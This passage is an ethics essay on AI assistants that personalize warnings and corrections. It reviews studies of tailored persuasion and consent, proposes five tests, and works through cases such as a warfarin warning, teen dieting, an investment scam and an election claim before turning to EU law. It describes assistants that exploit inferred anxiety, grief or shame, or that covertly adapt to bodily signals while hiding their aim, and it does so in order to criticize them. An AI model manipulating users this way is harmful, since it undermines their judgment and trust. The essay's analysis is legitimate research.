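Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, such as a surgeon cutting someone open. But people have to know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to change their minds. Many users of the main assistants never chose to turn memory on, because it was on by default. Those who did probably wanted to avoid repeating themselves.

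Case C requires much more than memory. The assistant infers that the user is anxious, uses that inference to write its reply, and words the reply so that the anxiety will change the user's mind. A user who agrees to one of these steps hasn't necessarily agreed to the next. For example, a patient who lets a doctor keep notes hasn't agreed to let the doctor use them to find the best way to frighten the patient.

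Surveys suggest that people make similar distinctions. In autumn 2019, researchers surveyed 3,216 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States about online personalization. Large majorities accepted it for films and music (77%, 84% and 88%, respectively), but 61% of Germans, 61% of Britons and 51% of Americans found personalized political advertising unacceptable. In each country, between 64% and 75% of people also rated personalized services as more acceptable, on average, than the data collection those services depend on. So users may like a tailored answer without accepting how the assistant produced it.

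More recent research finds that people prefer personalization they control. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries to rate the acceptability of six ways for an AI to learn about its users. On a 100-point scale, methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2, and methods that infer things about them averaged 52.5. Stated preferences and ratings of the AI's answers were the most acceptable sources. Psychological characteristics and bodily responses, the sources most useful for tailoring to traits, were the least acceptable. Chat history came in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

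For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their own chats, and each person rated about 12 of these inferences. Most people were more curious than upset, and comfort averaged 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, such as one person's possible social isolation, and 4.82 for those that were neither. Accuracy was not enough to make an inference welcome, since people didn't think it was useful for the system to know 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate.

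Comfort also depended on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company would use them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use them, and 2.34 when outside services would act on them. One participant felt comfortable with the company because they had chosen the convenience and so had "consented and signed away that violation". This is a kind of consent, but the participant sounds more resigned than approving.

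Both studies are limited evidence about corrections. The 18 ChatGPT users were mostly daily users who had volunteered to look at inferences about themselves, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most people. Neither team asked how people would feel if an assistant used an inferred trait to change their beliefs. The phrase "improving conversations" could cover that, but few people would read it that way.

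Context matters even for facts that users have stated openly. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), some of the 20 participants liked it when ChatGPT remembered a software project, but were less comfortable when it kept personal details across unrelated chats. Someone who mentions warfarin while asking about medicines would expect the assistant to consider it when they ask about ibuprofen, but someone who mentions a divorce while asking for help with a tax form would not expect it to affect a conversation about vaccines. On this view, users implicitly consent to the tailoring in case A by telling the assistant about their medicine. The tailoring in case B needs even less implied consent, since the assistant is answering a doubt the user has just raised.

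People can also consent to tailoring to their traits, if they do so specifically. Suppose a smoker tells an assistant, "Whenever I say I want a cigarette, scare me. Bring up my kids." The assistant would be using the smoker's fears to influence them, but on their instructions and toward their goal. The smoker could cancel the arrangement at any time. A general setting labeled "personalize my answers" has none of these features.

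Refusing must also be a real option. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should be able to turn off adaptation to their bodily signals without losing the service, and to do so during a conversation, not just on a consent screen at the start. The same rule would suit adaptation to inferred moods and personalities. But a user's consent cannot fix the lack of a public record, because other people have an interest in that record too.

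### Experiments with disclosure

Disclosure is easier to provide than consent, and lawmakers often rely on it. Whether it protects people depends on what they learn from it.

Carrella and colleagues tested warnings about targeting with 1,552 political ads that had appeared on Facebook in the UK. A language model had scored how well each ad would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. Participants came from the top and bottom 30% on that trait. Each saw five ads that did not target their personality and ten that did, five of which came with a pop-up warning. In the later two studies, the pop-up said that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale.

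| Study | People | Advantage of targeted ads (points) | Reduction from the pop-up (points) | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up made no practical difference, because its effect was reliably smaller than 0.126 points in all three studies. But 0.126 points is more than half of the targeting advantage in every study, so a pop-up could have removed most of the advantage and still counted as making no difference. A safer conclusion is that the warnings probably left most of the advantage in place.

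The ratings also measure how persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. Some people may have read the pop-up as a recommendation, since it said the ad suited them. Participants knew the researchers had taken their personality scores from surveys they had willingly answered. They might have reacted more strongly to learning that a company had inferred their personality without asking.

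Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to achieve even less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels had no effect on persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests why a label might fail in a chat. In that study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so the label added no information.

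A third group in the same experiment also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular position with facts and to hide that aim. For this group, the shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered most. The order to hide the aim probably made people suspicious, and an honest assistant would have no such order to reveal. When Costello and colleagues told people only that an AI would try to change their minds, its corrections still worked.

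None of these chatbots adapted to a user's traits. Wei and colleagues come closer with an experiment on heart rate and pupil size, which most people can't control. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured both signals. Each had four conversations of 6 to 8 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

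Before participants knew the chatbot was using their signals, they rated the adapting version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33). Afterward the gap was 0.33 points and no longer statistically significant. But over all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without it, and there was no clear sign that this difference shrank once they knew. One participant said that they knew the chatbot was using their signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

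If that pattern is right, disclosure can make people think less of a persuader without protecting them from its influence. But 24 people are too few to show that an effect persisted after disclosure. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ratings. The design also can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions to infer a mood, because the chatbot had either both or neither. The sensing versions asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might persuade people regardless of their heart signals.

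Some disclosures could even make people easier to persuade. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position seemed fixed, so they didn't come up with reasons for their own view.

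This doesn't fit well with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that labels made no difference, or with the earlier finding that conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In the labeling experiment, nearly everyone already knew it was an AI, so the labels told them nothing new. People may also argue less about whether to exercise in the morning, where little depends on the answer, than about a conspiracy theory they have believed for years.

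Tomaino's results suggest a more useful disclosure. When participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. An assistant that corrects a user could therefore add, "If you have evidence against this, tell me, and I'll reconsider." This would have to be true, so the assistant would have to change its mind for good evidence but not for mere insistence. But people who argue strengthen their existing opinions, including false ones, so the invitation could make a sound correction less effective.

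Another approach is to teach people to recognize targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, participants received information about their own personality and became better at spotting ads aimed at it. The researchers did not test whether this made the ads less persuasive.

### Disclosure that changes nothing

Disclosing that a message is tailored has value even if people change their minds just as much after being told. Surgeons explain the risks of an operation even though most patients go ahead, because patients have a right to know what someone is about to do to them, and the few who would refuse need the chance to do so.

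If disclosing the tailoring doesn't change its effect, that can also be a good sign, because an influence that works through relevant facts should still work when it is fully explained. Suppose the assistant in case A says, "I'm mentioning this because you told me you take warfarin." If the user is as worried as before, it's because the warfarin is a good reason to worry. In case B, the user already knows that the assistant is answering their doubt.

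In case C, an honest disclosure would read, "I chose this story because you seem anxious, and anxious people respond to it." Some users would be annoyed and stop reading. Others would be just as frightened, as people scream at horror films they know are fiction. Telling users why the story was chosen shows them some respect, but much less than leaving it out would.

Disclosure respects autonomy when users can act on it. A user who learns that an answer draws on their medicine list can correct the list. If the answer draws on a guess about their mood, telling them so should at least let them ask for the version everyone else gets. Without that option, the disclosure mainly protects the developer, who can say that the user knew about the tailoring.

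A disclosure that makes a correction less persuasive isn't necessarily a success. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had been told to persuade with facts, and learning its aim gave people a reason to check those facts, not to ignore them. If a correction is sound and disclosing its aim halves its effect, some people will keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. But a developer who hid the aim to prevent this would be relying on users' ignorance, and would lose their trust if they found out.

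### Weighing small benefits against privacy and trust

Lawyers and ethicists often judge an intrusion by whether it is proportionate, meaning that it serves its purpose, that no less intrusive method would achieve as much, and that its benefit outweighs its harm. Tailoring to traits is hard to justify on all three counts, because the evidence so far suggests that it adds little.

In the largest political experiments, the gain from using a whole profile was 0.43 points, part of which may have come from people's stated reasons. Kirk and colleagues, who measured which replies people liked rather than what they believed, found little benefit from personalization. Their participants compared replies from four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the first reply of a model with their personal details in its prompt 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model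 without those details. The personalized replies were shorter, which explains much of the gap. A model trained on each person's own ratings beat one trained on everyone's combined ratings by only 1.46 points out of 100.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyzed data on political ads and found that the difference between a good ad and a bad one is typically far larger than the difference between personalized and generic versions of the same ad. A developer who wants more effective corrections could therefore start by writing better generic ones, which is less intrusive than tailoring because it requires no information about users.

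Other evidence, however, suggests that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than its human opponent in 64.4% of the debate pairs where one side did better. Carrella and colleagues note that its advantage fell when it lacked that information. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* acknowledges that matching ads to personality has small effects, but estimates that 2,490 more people in every 100,000 would find an ad persuasive if its mismatch with their personality fell from the median level to zero. That could decide a close election, but the estimate counts people whose rating of an ad crosses the middle of a scale, not people who change their vote, and it assumes that every ad perfectly matches its viewer's personality.

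Tailoring messages to more people persuades more of them, but it also requires proportionally more profiles. If tailoring moves at most 7,000 people in a million across the midpoint, as calculated earlier, a company has to profile at least about 143 people for each one whose answer changes sides. The others give up some privacy and get almost nothing for it.

Claiming that trait data are more powerful than the experiments suggest does not easily help a developer's case, because a stronger effect would make the objection from power more serious and misuse more damaging. And if the effect is weak on average but strong for a few anxious or suggestible users, those users have the best claim to protection.

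The argument is hardest to defend when lives are at stake, because even a tiny gain may be worth having. Suppose a million users on an anticoagulant each plan to take ibuprofen for a week. At one extra bleed per 1,900 people, the ibuprofen would cause about 526 bleeds. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 60% heed a generic warning and 80% heed one that names their medicine. Using the medicine list would then prevent about 105 more bleeds than the generic warning. If adding trait data changed the decisions of a further 7,000 people, it would prevent fewer than 4 more.

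Reading a million people's moods could reduce trust and so lead to bleeds, which weakens the argument that preventing four bleeds justifies it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes research in which people often failed to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less once it disclosed them. If users learned that an assistant was exploiting their personalities, some would stop telling it things, including which medicines they take, and would lose the benefit of the more specific warning. If just 3.5% of users did this, the whole gain from the trait data would be lost.

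A user in a suicidal crisis is a harder case, because their life may be at stake and they may be in the state for which Mill made an exception. Their mood counts as a circumstance here because it changes the danger they are in, so the assistant should use it to decide whether to offer help. Whether the assistant should also choose the appeal most likely to work on that person, such as guilt about their children, depends partly on how often it would misjudge whether a user is in crisis.

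Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, and the assistant recognizes 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 5,085 people, of whom fewer than 2% were in danger. An unneeded offer of help would do little harm to most of the people flagged by mistake, but a message designed to make them feel guilty could hurt thousands who were merely sad. It could also make things worse for some of the 90 in crisis, who may already feel that they are a burden to their families.

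If careful trials showed that a personal appeal saved lives when nothing else did, proportionality would favor using it. Even then, the assistant would not have to guess which appeal to make. Crisis counselors already help people write safety plans while they are well, listing people to call and their own reasons for living. An assistant could store such a plan at the user's request and bring it up when needed.

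## Where does the line fall in particular cases?

The arguments about manipulation, consent and power lead to five questions that a designer can ask about any tailored message:

- **Purpose:** Did the user share this information for a purpose like the present one, or did the assistant infer it or carry it over from an unrelated chat?
- **Relevance:** Does the information change what is true or important for this user, or only what will move them?
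- **Same facts:** Would every user in the same circumstances get the same material facts, with the same degree of certainty?
- **Showing:** Would the user accept the tailoring if the assistant showed it to them?
- **Refusal:** Can the user turn the tailoring down and still get a useful answer?

### The arguments behind the tests

The purpose test comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information travels in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to assistants with memory. Its example is a cancer survivor in a country that lets people keep an old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it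 refers to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk. Although the survivor chose to turn memory on and each step is lawful, moving the information into a setting where it doesn't belong causes harm.

Real users describe milder versions of this problem. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans who use or used assistants regularly. With memory, participants didn't have to explain their needs again in every chat, but the assistants also brought up their disabilities where they weren't relevant. The interviewer's assistant had put a fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

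The relevance test rests on the objection that manipulators use reasons merely as tools to influence people. A designer can apply it by changing the fact about the user and asking whether the advice should change too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why this matters. In it, 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to defend, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of who the participant was. For half of the participants, the AI also had to tie every reply to something about their life, such as their job, income or household.

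When the AI had these personal details, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Both groups heard the same evidence about the companies, and the AI had read everyone's reasons for their first ranking, so the difference came from the details about people's lives and values. Income and age can matter to an investor, so the arguments probably sounded relevant. But the AI would have used the same income and age to defend the opposite ranking, so they weren't reasons to prefer either one.

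The researchers chose stocks of similar merit, so a small change in opinion could reverse a ranking. People's ratings of how likely they were to invest shifted toward the AI's ranking by the same amount with and without the personal details. Tailoring seems to have changed close choices, and the result doesn't show that personal details can overturn a firm belief. The closeness of the choices may be why the effect looks so much larger than the 0.43 points in the political experiments.

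The same-facts test addresses the worry that a company could use private messages to tell different people different things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, similarly says that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question, and counts selective emphasis and omission as possible forms of steering. The test has to compare users in the same circumstances, because someone who takes warfarin needs a fact that others don't. A designer could vary a user's politics or mood while keeping their medicines the same, and check that neither the facts nor the stated certainty changes.

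The showing test extends an idea about honesty from Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening." A designer can also ask whether a user would consent to tailoring if they understood it, as long as the designer imagines how the user would answer before the message has affected them. Users' satisfaction afterward is a poor guide. In the stock experiment, people noticed that the AI was using their personal details and felt more influenced by it, but their trust in it showed no detectable change.

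The refusal test, whether users can turn the tailoring down, follows from consent. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, argues that influencing people need not be wrong if they can see it happening, can knowingly refuse it and are being helped toward their own goals. ChatGPT users can open a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates memory, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), but they then lose the useful parts of the profile too. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed wanted to control where the assistant could use a fact and how long it kept it. Four of the eight who discussed a switch for each message didn't want one. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing an unpersonalized answer beside the personalized one, which would let users refuse the tailoring and still get an answer.

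### Where the tests conflict

Suppose a user mentions taking warfarin while asking about travel insurance and, a month later, asks about ibuprofen. The assistant should warn the user about combining the two. A strict reading of the purpose test would rule this out, because the user mentioned warfarin for a different reason, but we should make an exception here because the danger is serious and almost anyone would want the warning. If the assistant has only guessed that the user takes warfarin, it can ask.

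Explaining why a warning applies to a particular user can expose private information. If the assistant reads aloud a warning that begins "Because you take an HIV medicine", the user's family could overhear it and learn about the illness. The assistant could instead say that a new drug may not be safe with one of the user's medicines, and let the user open the details in private.

Letting users refuse tailoring can conflict with safety. A user who opens a temporary chat loses the reminder about warfarin, so the assistant should give the generic warning about blood thinners instead. The same-facts test can conflict with making warnings easier to understand, because a short warning for a weak reader has to omit some details. The short version should keep any exception that could change what the reader does.

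These conflicts are easier to settle if some tests carry more weight than others. An assistant should always apply the same-facts test, because no user setting can make a lopsided account of the evidence accurate. It should set aside the relevance test only in response to a specific request, as when the smoker asks it to bring up their children whenever they want a cigarette. The purpose, showing and refusal tests protect the user's control over information, which a serious danger can sometimes outweigh.

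### The original cases

The warfarin warning in case A passes every test if the user mentioned the medicine while asking about their health. Any other user who takes warfarin would get the same warning, and a user who objects to the tailoring can delete the entry and still get the generic warning.

The answer in case B also passes, as long as it includes any weakness in the trials that the assistant would mention to someone who asked a neutral question.

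Case C fails most of the tests. The assistant inferred the user's anxiety, which is irrelevant to the question. The user would probably reject the tactic if shown it, but can't refuse a tactic they don't know about. The case may also fail the same-facts test, because a calmer user with the same question would have learned about the trials.

### A teenager asking about extreme dieting

A user asks for a plan to lose a lot of weight in two weeks by eating almost nothing. They have never given their age, but earlier chats were about homework and a school dance, so the assistant infers that they are about 15.

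Age is a circumstance here, because severe dieting can interfere with growth. But the assistant has inferred it from chats about something else, so using it fails the purpose test. OpenAI uses inferred age despite this problem. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes its system for predicting whether an account belongs to a minor. When the system isn't confident, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18, though adults can verify their age. The rules for teenagers require ChatGPT to put their safety ahead of other goals and to take extra care with body image and disordered eating.

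Critics can object that the assistant has to guess everyone's age and treat many adults as children to protect some teenagers. Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the response that would be best as a policy. Suppose 100 of them are under 18, and the assistant recognizes 90 of these but wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors. It would then flag 180 people, half of them adults.

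How much it matters if the assistant mistakes an adult for a teenager depends on how it then responds. Eating almost nothing is dangerous for adults too, so the assistant should decline to write the plan for anyone, explain the danger and offer safer help. If it suspects the user is a teenager, it would add that their body is still growing and suggest talking to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor. An adult who gets this extra advice by mistake loses very little. The objection would be much stronger if a wrong guess kept adults from getting ordinary advice about weight or help with a diet their doctor had prescribed.

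A profile can make an assistant less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how remembered details can lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. For example, a teenager who often chats about wrestling might ask about losing weight and get a plan for reaching a lower weight class. An assistant should therefore not remove protections because of a guess about the user, though it may add them.

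The hardest question is whether urgent danger justifies an emotional appeal. Suppose the assistant remembers that the user is ashamed of their hair. It could warn them that starving can make hair fall out, which is true and might frighten them more than a warning about their heart. A defender of this warning could say that the user is a child in danger, that Mill's case against paternalism exempts children, and that most parents would say whatever worked. Anthropic's rules allow appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", and a warning about hair loss is arguably both.

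But this warning appeals to the user's worry about their appearance, which may be why they are dieting. It could stop this diet but strengthen the worry, making another diet more likely. A developer would need good evidence that such appeals protect teenagers before taking that risk.

Urgent danger justifies a grave tone, but not searching the profile for what this teenager is most ashamed of. The assistant can tell them that they could faint or develop a dangerous heart rhythm, and that someone who has already stopped eating needs medical help now. That message is emotional, but the emotion fits the danger, and everyone in the same danger would get the same message.

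### An older user and an investment scam

A 74-year-old user has met a man in an online group who guarantees a return of 4% a week. The man has told the user not to involve the bank, saying that banks want to hold on to people's savings. The user asks the assistant how to raise their transfer limit and explains that they have distrusted banks since one froze their account years ago.

A generic warning might read:

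> Guaranteed high returns are a common sign of fraud. Don't send money to someone you have only met online. Speak to your bank before you make a transfer.

The advice is sound, but it sends this user to the one institution they won't listen to, and the scammer has already told them to ignore it. A tailored warning could answer the user's reason:

> You said your bank treated you badly, so here are some checks that don't rely on it. At 4% a week, $10,000 would grow to about $77,000 in a year, and no honest investment can guarantee that. You can look up the company on the financial regulator's website, but it's safer to type in the address yourself than to follow a link he sends. Scammers often tell people not to involve the bank, because banks sometimes stop these payments. If you have already sent money, I would call the bank now, even if you don't trust it, because it may be able to get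 the money back.

The distrust is relevant because it changes which checks the user will make. The last sentence is there because of the same-facts test. An assistant built only to please the user would not mention the bank, and the user would lose the best chance of recovering the money. The user's age matters very little, since a guaranteed return of 4% a week is a warning sign at any age.

The assistant could go further and use the distrust against the scammer, perhaps by claiming that the man works with the banks, but that would be a lie. It could also say truthfully that the user's late wife would have hated to see the savings disappear, but using grief to stop the payment would be tailoring to a trait. Isolation, in contrast, is a real circumstance here, because someone who lives alone may have nobody to check the offer with. Kempermann and colleagues told the professionals who wrote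 their profiles to consider it as one source of vulnerability, and the assistant can respond to it by suggesting a fraud helpline.

The strongest argument for using the user's grief is that the scammer already uses it. He may write every morning, ask about the user's health and mention the late wife by name. An assistant that talks only about arithmetic and regulators could be less persuasive than he is, and the user could lose their savings. If only a personal appeal will delay the transfer for a day, refusing to make one looks like vanity about the assistant's principles.

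One reply is that the appeal would work just as well if the assistant were wrong about the investment. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personal details moved people toward a ranking that the researchers had assigned by rotation. People with less investing experience felt more influenced than experienced investors (5.14 against 4.29 on a seven-point scale), so the users who most need protection from scammers may also be the most vulnerable to an assistant's mistakes. Another reply is that a user who learns to act on messages that invoke a dead spouse will be easier for the next scammer to persuade.

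The argument still has some force if the user is about to send the payment and the plain warning has failed. But the assistant should first try other ways to create delay, such as urging the user to wait 24 hours or to read the offer aloud to a friend, before it uses the user's grief. An honest investment would still look sound after either of these.

### A partisan and an election claim

In an invented election for governor, a supporter of the losing party believes that 9,000 votes cast in the names of dead people decided the result. A generic correction might read:

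> State auditors checked all 9,000 names against death records and found six votes cast in the names of dead people. Nearly all the other names belonged to living voters who shared a name and birth year with someone who had died. The winner's margin was 8,000 votes.

The assistant knows from earlier chats which party the user supports, so it adds two sentences:

> The official who ordered the audit belongs to your party and campaigned for the candidate who lost. She accepted the result even though she had good reason to want a different one.

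These sentences contain evidence, though they may also look like an appeal to group loyalty. People rarely admit things that hurt their own side unless they believe them. Suppose an official from the losing party would accept a clean result 90% of the time and a fraudulent one 10% of the time, while for an official from the winning party the figures are 98% and 70%. Someone who starts out thinking that fraud is as likely as not should be 90% confident that the result is clean if the losing party's official accepts it, but only 58% confident if the winning party's official does.

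That reasoning is just as good for a neutral reader or a supporter of the winning party. So the generic correction should mention the official's party, with "the losing party" in place of "your party". The assistant then doesn't need to know how the user votes. If it mentions the official's party only to people who support that party, the designer should suspect that the words "your party" are persuading them, rather than the reasoning.

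Other sources would fail the relevance test, such as a retired football star who is popular with the user's party and has said it is time to accept the result. The athlete knows nothing about the audit, so the quotation could persuade the user only because the user likes the athlete.

Defenders of party sources can fairly reply that hardly anyone can check an audit themselves, so everyone relies on people they trust, and it is reasonable to trust people who share one's values. If a voter dismisses the auditors as partisan, repeating their findings may achieve nothing. On this view, citing a source the voter trusts lets them consider the evidence.

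Their opponents can reply that picking every source by party teaches people to judge claims by who makes them, and gives the two sides separate sets of authorities on the same election. A source chosen this way can also mislead. If one official from the user's party accepts the result and nine dispute it, the statement "an official from your party accepts the result" is true but gives a false picture of its officials' views. The user should know about the nine officials' disagreement, even though it wouldn't make the audit wrong.

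The disagreement is easier to resolve when the user raises the subject. If they ask, "Has anyone on our side looked into this?", the assistant should name the official's party, say that others in the party disagree, and say whether those others have evidence. If the user hasn't asked, the assistant should choose sources based on what they know and what they stood to lose by speaking.

Keeping the user's political party out of the prompt also guards against sycophancy, which *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) links to stored beliefs and identities. An assistant that uses the user's party to find a persuasive source might also use it to soften the correction.

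### The verdicts

The table separates acceptable from unacceptable versions of each harder case, because the verdict depends on how the assistant uses what it knows.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: warning a user who takes warfarin about ibuprofen | Acceptable, and the assistant should do it | The medicine changes the user's risk |
| B: answering a doubt about how fast developers tested a vaccine | Acceptable | The user gave the reason, provided the assistant doesn't hide weaknesses in the trials |
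| C: frightening an anxious user about a disease | Unacceptable | The anxiety changes only how easily the message moves them |
| Dieting: extra protection for a suspected teenager | Acceptable | Age changes the risk, and a wrong guess costs an adult little |
| Dieting: a warning aimed at the teenager's shame about their looks | Unacceptable without strong evidence that it protects teenagers | It may feed the worry behind the diet |
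| Scam: checks that don't depend on the bank | Acceptable | They answer the user's stated distrust, and the warning still says when to call the bank |
| Scam: an appeal to the user's grief | Unacceptable while other ways to delay the payment remain | It would work equally well if the assistant were wrong |
| Election: an official who accepted her own side's defeat | Acceptable, but everyone should get it | Her acceptance is evidence whatever the reader's party |
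| Election: a popular party supporter with no knowledge of the audit | Unacceptable | It persuades only through loyalty |

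## What do laws and developers' rules require, and how could anyone check?

The EU's ban on manipulative AI probably permits the frightening vaccine message in case C, while EU data protection law makes the helpful warfarin warning in case A harder to give. Lawmakers wrote both with other problems in mind. No major law in the EU, the United States or the UK deals specifically with tailored corrections. The closest rules cover manipulation, personal data and advertising.

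### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to general-purpose assistants as well as specialized products. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

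The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. They are not binding (Pingen, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025), but they are the most detailed official account of how lawful persuasion differs from illegal manipulation. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

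A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
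- The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The condition about techniques is broad. One of the European Commission's examples is "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages, or exploits their weaknesses, to the point of causing significant harm. The technique doesn't have to be secret, since the ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional either, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. A model may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative answers got good ratings. The Commission would not count manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer took suitable precautions.

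The distortion must be substantial. Authorities would normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, but for highly personalized messages they may look at the particular individual instead, which matters if tailoring strongly affects only a few users. Accuracy is not a complete defense. The Commission cites a consumer law ruling that correct information can still mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way.

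The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban the most. The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. That chatbot would be illegal even if its developer meant well. Under the same guidelines, the ban doesn't apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the benefit to health. This article can therefore permit a hidden method if the result is good, but El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person's decision-making process regardless of the result.

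Article 5(1)(b) drops the requirement that the system impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because vulnerable people may already find such decisions harder. But the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as such a situation because anyone can experience it. An anxious mood is probably excluded for the same reason, although a long-term anxiety disorder could count as a disability.

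The guidelines distinguish banned practices from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about the system's aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information for themselves. Consent can also make a difference. For example, the guidelines would allow an app to teach a language by subliminal techniques if its users had freely agreed to this and knew how it worked. A message that falls short of these standards is not automatically illegal, because the ban applies only when all its conditions are met.

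### Cases A and C under the AI Act

| Condition | Case A: the warfarin warning | Case C: the frightening vaccine message |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | No, the assistant states a relevant risk | Probably, because it chose the scene to exploit the user's anxiety |
| Impaired decision | No, the user can decide with better information | Possibly, if fear crowds out the question about the trials |
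| Significant harm | No, the warning makes a bleed less likely | Usually not, if the vaccine is safe and the user gets it |
| Exploiting age, disability or social situation | No | Only if the anxiety amounts to a disability or the assistant also exploits the user's age or situation |

Case C falls outside the ban mainly because vaccination is good for most people. If an assistant used the same technique to frighten an anxious user away from a vaccine or a necessary medicine, serious harm would be likely and the message could be illegal. The law therefore lets developers frighten people toward a conclusion as long as the conclusion is right. This gives people little protection if the developer is wrong, since nobody would learn of the mistake until people were at risk.

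It is reasonable for the AI Act to concentrate on serious harm, because regulators can't police every exaggeration and the fines are large. But this means that complying with Article 5 does not show that an assistant respects its users' judgment. Severe fright could itself count as psychological harm, for instance if an assistant repeatedly sent frightening scenes to someone with a panic disorder. The Commission notes that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first.

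None of this obliges an assistant to give the warning in case A. The European Commission's guidelines leave liability for harm to other laws, including a new product liability directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026. The directive covers software and treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If an assistant ignored its own record that a user takes warfarin, and the user then had a bleed, the user could argue that the assistant was defective. The developer could reply that the directive's preamble excludes pure information, and that a bad answer is information. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

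### Personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies handle information about people in the EU. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict their health, interests or behavior. An assistant that infers a user's anxiety from their writing is profiling them. The GDPR permits profiling, but the company must have a legal basis for it, must explain it, and must not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

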